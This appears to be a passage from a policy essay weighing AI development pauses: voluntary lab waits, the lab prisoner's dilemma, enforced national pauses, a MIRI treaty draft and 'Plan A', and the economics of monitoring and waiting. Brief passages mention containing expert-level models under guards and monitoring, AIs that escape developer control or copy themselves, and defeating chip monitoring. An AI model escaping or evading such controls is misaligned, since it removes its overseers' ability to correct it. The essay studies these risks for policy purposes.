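The 14-day wait does better because it would apply to every new model. If Anthropic kept to it the whole time AI was taking over AI research, the group expects a median delay of about two weeks in fully automating that research and about four weeks in AI becoming able to do nearly all white-collar work. The second delay is longer than the wait itself because each model helps build the next, so the delays add up. Amodei has proposed that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. All these figures are medians of very wide ranges.

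A pause can also be judged by the work done during it. Anthropic wanted to secure its next model before there was anything to steal, and six weeks of security work could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

The estimate also matters for what Anthropic would lose by pausing. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead. But if research catches up on nearly all of the lost time, the lead shrinks by much less, and Anthropic mainly loses some weeks of sales from a better model. That catching up makes a pause of this kind bearable, but it also means the pause causes little delay.

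### The prisoner's dilemma among laboratories

Companies usually explain their reluctance to stop alone as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if neither does. The numbers in this made-up example are one laboratory's monthly payoff.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory pauses** | 8 | 1 |
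| **Laboratory continues** | 10 | 4 |

Continuing pays more whatever the rival does, so both laboratories continue and get 4 each instead of 8.

The dilemma is weaker when the same companies face each other month after month, because each can answer a breach by resuming its own work. Suppose a breach ends the pause for good once the rival discovers it, *k* months later. Keeping to the pause is then the better choice if

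*δ*ᵏ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*)

*T* is the payoff from continuing alone (10), *R* the payoff when both pause (8) and *P* the payoff when both continue (4). *δ* is the weight a company gives to next month's payoff compared with this month's. The right-hand side is one third, so with a *δ* of 0.9 the pause can hold as long as a breach comes to light within ten months. If continuing alone paid 20, the breach would have to come to light within two months. A company that expects somebody to win the race soon has a low *δ*, because there may be no later months in which to punish it. With a *δ* of 0.7 and the original payoffs, the limit falls to three months.

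This is a good argument for embedded evaluators, who could shorten *k* to days or weeks. It also supports conditional pauses. *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) describes a scheme in which a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work and tells the other developers, who pause related work too. They resume once they have taken precautions and reached agreed safety thresholds. No company has to stop without knowing what its rivals will do, though the first to pause still has to report its own failure.

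The payoffs can also change. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out the theory that Anthropic can start a "Race to the Top". Amodei asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This may work well when a company would rather adopt a practice than lose a good researcher, but it is much less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Anthropic also races towards superintelligence to lead, which encourages others to do the same.

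The dilemma is worse when a company believes it is more cautious than its competitors. A reader who defended Anthropic in the discussion of the six-week delay gave the example of a company that thinks AI has an 80% chance of going well in its own hands and 60% in a competitor's. To that company, stopping alone looks like a mistake. But every laboratory can think this about itself, although they can't all be right.

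In 2026, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks and Anthropic postponed a major run for six, without any agreement that others would follow. These pauses suggest that the competitive dilemma constrains the companies less than they sometimes imply. Competition seems to have limited the length of the pauses more than it prevented them. Nobody has yet tested whether a company would stop alone for a year.

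### Free to slow down already

David Sacks, who advises President Trump and was the White House AI adviser until March 2026, sees no need for a special arrangement because, if Anthropic and OpenAI are the frontier, they can agree not to build superintelligence. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks rejected any suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Sacks also opposed an approval process that would replace product liability, which lets people sue a maker for the harm its product causes. He told CBS News that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, 2026).

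Sacks is right that each company can stop its own work today. Altman partly agreed, saying OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). A joint pause is harder because American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to limit output, and a company's lawyers may hesitate to rely on a presidential adviser's assurance that a safety agreement is different.

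Liability also works best when the harm is small enough for the company to pay for. Amodei's worst case for the next year is a takeover of computers across the internet that does hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that could pay only $100 billion would have no financial reason to care about damage beyond that amount, and if it thought the chance of disaster was small, it might accept a risk that society would not.

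### Whose interests a slowdown serves

Other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei's September essay made the case to "stop open source" and concentrate economic and technological power in Anthropic (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). After the essay, Anthropic's head of public policy called for a national testing law and for blocking sales of the most advanced chips to China.

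The suspicion is reasonable, since a common speed limit would preserve the ranking of developers and Anthropic is near the top. Large companies can also afford evaluators and safety departments more easily than start-ups can. A developer that publishes its model's parameters may be unable to comply with a rule requiring it to withdraw an unsafe model.

But some of Amodei's requests would be odd for a company seeking protection. In *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei arguing that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could be stricter. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable even when they follow the rules. And a rule that serves a company's interests can still be good. DuPont expected to profit from the CFC treaty, which still protected the ozone layer. The more useful question is whether the limits would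 bind Anthropic as tightly as its competitors.

### Steps that may be too small

The AI Futures Project's estimates also suggest that the voluntary measures fall far short of Amodei's goal of an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to look further ahead, to superintelligence. They found that a 60-day wait would delay it by 126 days. The 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted would delay it by 37 days, because researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the one being held back.

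OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another kind of limit, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A lower figure usually means a more capable model. Developers would commit not to go below a set perplexity until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) concludes that this would be good but less good than other options, partly because companies could game it. For instance, a model that never learned to use the letter Z could be extremely capable and still predict ordinary text badly enough to stay within the limit. Pachocki also acknowledges that the limit would miss improvements made after pretraining.

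Lifland would rather pause AI research and development itself, as soon as possible. Amodei considers a full pause infeasible and undesirable, because it would give up great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. They disagree mainly about how long it will take to make much stronger models safe. Amodei thinks good choices can make the risks very small, and that even a year or two would help a great deal. Lifland expects the work to take many years, much longer than the American lead over China, so he thinks a pause by American companies alone could not last long enough.

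## Pauses that governments enforce

A company that stops alone risks losing customers to its rivals, but a government can order every developer in the country to stop at the same time. It can't order developers abroad to stop, so a country that wants to keep its lead can't pause for much longer than rival countries need to catch up unless it reaches an agreement with them.

### Nineteen days without two models

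On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced frontier models from the market, and they returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. A June executive order had called for a voluntary framework giving officials access to top models up to 30 days before release, but it disclaimed any licensing requirement. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

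Officials could rely on an existing law, and anyone could see whether the models were still on sale. A halt to training would be much harder to check, and a company that withdraws one model can keep training the next. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about its testing framework, so outsiders can hardly tell what would trigger another withdrawal.

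### Slowing development in one country

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four ways to slow development itself. The simplest is a temporary pause in which companies must use all their computing power to serve customers. They would keep earning money but could not train anything. They could still store up data for later and make their models cheaper to run.

A looser rule would reserve at least 70% of computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Auditors would struggle to tell safety research from other research, so companies would have to publish the results of any research done with the 25%. A company that used this share to improve its models would then pay the whole cost but share the benefit with its competitors. Alternatively, the government could bar companies from using a model for AI research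 until nine months after it finished training.

The group's favourite option, if the government could run it competently, is a limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government might cap it at 1% a month. That cap would still allow a lot of risk. If three companies operated at the limit for a year, that would be 36 company-months, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe would be 0.99³⁶, or about 70%.

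The AI Futures Project admits that this limit is enormously high. It starts from an illustrative 75% chance of a takeover if companies develop AI at full speed, and guesses that the United States could reduce this to about 40% without falling behind China. Anyone who accepts those numbers has a strong reason to want China in the agreement.

### Two international proposals

The most detailed proposals are Plan A, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), and the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both depend on the United States and China and would move nearly all AI chips into monitored data centres.

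| | Treaty draft | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| **Forbidden** | Training with more than 10²⁴ operations; research that makes general models more capable | Exceeding a shared ceiling on capability; secret research; publishing frontier models' parameters |
| **Allowed** | Using existing models; small training runs; approved work such as medical AI | Training, selling and using models below the ceiling |
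| **Who checks** | Inspectors from both countries and a joint technical body | Auditors from both countries, and anyone who reads the published research |
| **How it ends** | When researchers can show that superintelligence would be safe, possibly after decades | Around 2040, if researchers have solved alignment |
| **Weak conditions it tries to repair** | Number of actors and detection | Forgone benefit and detection |

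### The treaty draft

A ban on superintelligence needs a clear test for what it forbids. The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but nobody can safely test whether an AI has that ability. The draft therefore presumes that anyone who exceeds its computing limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so inspectors only have to measure the amount of computing. A 1974 treaty similarly relied on a measurable limit, capping underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons.

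The United States and China would form an executive council, and each could veto any decision. Training runs using between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Developers could train older models further, using up to 10²³ operations. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the limits for up to 30 days. Countries that stayed out would have no access to large numbers of AI chips.

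The ban on research is probably the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one is necessary, because better methods would let people train dangerous models with fewer chips. They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency, citing an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress at once. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers may be enough to enforce the ban. But many researchers would have to give up their current work.

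The draft agreement does less to address the benefits people would give up. People could keep using today's models, and the technical body could allow larger training runs for medicine or self-driving cars, but a halt could last decades. The conditions for lifting it include a years-long record of solving alignment problems and a consensus that the methods would work on superintelligence. Scher and colleagues concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but they want an agreement that can last much longer in case five years is not enough.

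### Plan A

Plan A tries to give both countries most of what they want from AI while they wait. It takes the form of a story about the years to 2040, in which the American government makes only good decisions and everyone else behaves realistically. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, it is a recommendation and not a prediction. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in the story in 2030. With one, events go roughly like this:

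1. In 2029 the United States and China agree to avoid a race. They declare their chips, and the world briefly stops training new models.
2. Training resumes in data centres that both sides audit. The two governments set a ceiling on capability and raise it together.
3. In 2035 they stop raising it, once AI matches the best human experts. Guards and monitoring systems keep these models inside the data centres, where they work on alignment.
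4. In 2040, after researchers have solved alignment, development restarts.

If this works, very little of the benefit is lost. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy roughly doubles every year, and only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a contributor to the plan, describes a payment to every citizen that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Daniel Kokotajlo, who heads the AI Futures Project, told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers." But if expert-level AI were much less productive than this, governments would have less reason to be patient.

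The deal would require companies to publish their methods, but not their models' parameters, so that everyone could see what the others were doing. China has an incentive to agree because it would otherwise expect to lose the race, so an enforced tie would be an improvement. The United States has less incentive because it is ahead. Still, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, the deal would let both countries make sure their systems are safe without fearing that the other will use the time to get ahead.

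Publishing methods also helps anyone who has hidden chips. The plan's forecasters think inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, and that a secret project with the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to become decisive. If a country had 10 million chips, the hidden share would be 150,000, more than the 100,000 that the site for GPT-6 Astra needed. The estimate of more than a decade therefore depends heavily on how much having so few chips for experiments would slow the project. A reader of the announcement wanted to keep new methods secret, but Kokotajlo replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

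Another problem is that both countries would build huge data centres during the pause, which either could use to race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, compares this to halting a fire outside a city and then filling the city with dry wood. A defector could also quickly apply every published method that the agreement had banned.

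Plan A would make the new data centres easy to destroy. China would build its data centres in Canada, where American forces could reach them, and the United States would build its data centres in Mongolia. If the deal failed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from seizing them. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that this could encourage sabotage or a rush to act during a false alarm, and that Canada and Mongolia might not agree. This arrangement seems to be the weakest part of the plan. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because each side's weapons can survive an attack, but these data centres would lose their value if attacked.

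The plan's supporters prefer these risks to a complete halt because they doubt any deal can last for decades. The main American–Russian nuclear treaties lasted about thirty years, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely two. *A short summary of AI 2040* quotes a passage saying that even a well-run halt would plausibly collapse within about a decade, perhaps into a more dangerous race. Someone who expects a deal to last, or who thinks training stronger models would do little for safety, should prefer the halt.

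### Less time to respond each year

Secret projects get faster as computing power grows during a pause. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan calculates when this would end an agreement. In the model, one country is six months behind the leader. Both pause, but their computing power keeps doubling every six months, though quadrupling it only doubles the speed of research. The follower initially gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas, so it slows down as it catches up.

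A follower that starts cheating on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but one that starts two years later needs only 5.7 months, even though the capability gap is the same.

Each country then decides whether to comply. In Gan's example, complying is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race is worth 1, and cheating successfully is worth 3.2. A cheater who is caught in time ends up in the race. If *p* is the chance of being caught in time, complying is at least as good as cheating when

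2.5 ≥ 1 × *p* + 3.2 × (1 − *p*)

so *p* has to be at least 32%. If inspectors find a secret project at an average rate of *m* per month and the project takes *w* months, then *p* = 1 − e^(−*mw*). Reaching 32% requires *mw* to be at least 0.383. Monitoring costs each country 27 × *m*, and both will refuse to pay if the agreement leaves them with less than the 1 they would get from racing.

| Months into the pause | Months needed to catch up | Monitoring rate needed per month | Value of the agreement after monitoring costs |
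|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, it would last until month 31.8, close to the end of the planned three-year pause. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never sign. Requiring both countries to do the same safety research makes complying more valuable and extends the agreement to month 25.5. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

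Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The example also requires only a 32% chance of detection, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, but a country that cheats anyway still escapes detection 68% of the time. Raising the chance of detection to 95% on the first day would cost each country about 6.7 in the example's units, more than four times what it gains from the agreement. If the danger were irreversible, monitoring would have to be far cheaper than in this example, or governments would have to limit the number of new chips.

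### What waiting is worth

A pause is worthwhile only if people learn something or become safer during it. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) study a technology that may turn out to be good or bad and that nobody can scale back once it has grown. People can learn which it is by using it or by waiting.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that a technology would add $1 trillion a year at full scale and a 20% chance that it would do $3 trillion of damage a year. On average, it would add $0.2 trillion a year, or $2 trillion over ten years. The table shows the average ten-year gains, in trillions of dollars, from starting at full scale, waiting a year, and spending the first year at a tenth of full scale.

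| | Full scale at once | Wait a year | A tenth for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible; the truth comes out after a year | 2.0 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| Irreversible; only use reveals the truth | 2.0 | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Reversible; the truth comes out after a year | 7.4 | 7.2 | 7.2 |

Waiting is very valuable in the top row because it avoids irreversible damage. It is useless if only experience can reveal the danger, and unnecessary if people can undo their mistakes. Starting small works well in all three cases.

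Koh and Sanguanmoo prove a more general result about a company that may know more than its regulator and care less about harm to others. The regulator should cap the technology's scale, raise the cap as evidence comes in, and let the company go more slowly if it wants to. No tax or other rule gives society a better worst-case guarantee, and this cap is the only such rule that a regulator would have no reason to abandon later.

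Plan A's rising ceiling works much like this cap. But the theoretical model has only one company and one regulator, so no competitor can overtake the company while it waits. It also assumes that nothing can be undone, which isn't true of every use of AI. Anthropic took two AI models off the market within days, but developers can't recall a model once its parameters are public. The argument for waiting is therefore strongest before releasing a model's parameters or training a model that might escape its developer's control.

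### Fifteen ways to lose the option

Governments that do not want a pause now might still want to be able to impose one later. Barnett sorts 15 ways of losing that ability by how easily governments could reverse them.

| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| More efficient training methods | Existing chips become impossible to track | Someone defeats the monitoring of chips |
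| New kinds of AI, or large gains from running models for longer | New chip production becomes impossible to track | AI companies gain too much influence |
| Someone trains a catastrophically dangerous model | Training spreads across many small sites | States refuse inspections |
| Someone releases such a model | Limits on research fail | Nobody is willing to punish violations |
| Someone releases an AI that can survive and copy itself without help | Society comes to depend on AI | |
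| | Relations between the great powers change | |

Three of the four reversible problems are political. A government that refuses inspections today can accept them after a frightening accident, but the accident would not make anyone forget an efficient training method or delete the copies of a dangerous model. If governments wait for favourable politics, a pause may no longer work by the time they agree to one.

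Nobody knows exactly when these points of no return will come, so Barnett recommends acting early with measures that would not themselves halt AI. Governments could require new chips to report their location, keep chip production in a few places, and make developers disclose what their models can do. They could also encourage small companies to rent computing power in large data centres instead of buying chips. This would be a modest precaution for someone who thinks a pause may be necessary, though it would make small companies more dependent on the largest ones.

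### What Washington and Beijing say

The US and Chinese governments have both published strategies to expand AI quickly. The White House subtitled its July 2025 action plan *Winning the Race*. That month, China proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation and called for joint work on safety. In August, its State Council set a target of more than 90% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2030.

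The United States and China have since taken a few steps towards each other. Amodei mentions a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House announced in September 2026 around the time of a state visit. In the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence supports placing outside evaluators inside AI companies. A hotline could help build the trust that an agreement needs, but it does not limit anyone's training. It is also unclear how Washington could win the AI race while agreeing to stay level with China.

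### The case against an enforced pause

The political evidence so far supports Amodei's view that a full pause is infeasible. Scher and colleagues agree that the political will for a treaty does not exist today, and propose starting with smaller steps such as sharing information. Supporters of Plan A hope a crisis will change minds and want a plan ready when it does. The ozone hole helped bring about the CFC treaty in this way, but neither superpower thought its security depended on CFCs.

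Amodei's fear that authoritarian states would develop powerful AI first is a strong argument against a long pause by the United States alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into such a pause. The argument is weaker against a pause that the United States and China can both verify. Even a pause by the United States alone may help, because Chinese companies would have fewer new American models to learn from.

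In Gan's model, if the first country to finish its AI can protect everyone from the other's, a one-year pause by the leader alone to do safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80% in a race to 29%. If the first country can't provide that protection, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99% to 94%. These figures reflect the model's assumptions and aren't estimates of the real risk, but they suggest that a careful leader gains little if a careless follower remains dangerous.

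Enforcement could also concentrate power. Under the treaty draft, governments would track chips, monitor researchers and control the largest data centres, and two countries would hold the vetoes. Scher and colleagues reply that without a treaty, one to ten people might control superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only if someone is likely to build a superintelligence and keep control of it. A government could abuse the new powers either way. Fixed limits on computing power would reduce this danger because they apply equally to every company, whereas officials who judge each model separately could punish a company they dislike.

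The last objection is that a pause would delay cures. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose stronger AI would prevent half of those deaths as soon as it arrived, which is very optimistic. A five-year delay would then result in 150 million preventable deaths, equal to just under 2% of the people now alive. If only people now alive count, the delay would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about two percentage points to be worthwhile. A thirty-year delay would result in 900 million preventable deaths and would have to reduce the chance by about 11 points.

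Many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around 10%, according to Scher and colleagues. At that level, a five-year pause would be worthwhile if it removed only a fifth of the risk, while a thirty-year halt would not be worthwhile even if it removed all of the risk. The case for a longer pause would be stronger if future generations were counted, or if existing models and medical exceptions could still provide cures. Scher and colleagues are willing to wait for decades because they think the danger on the current path is much greater than 10%.
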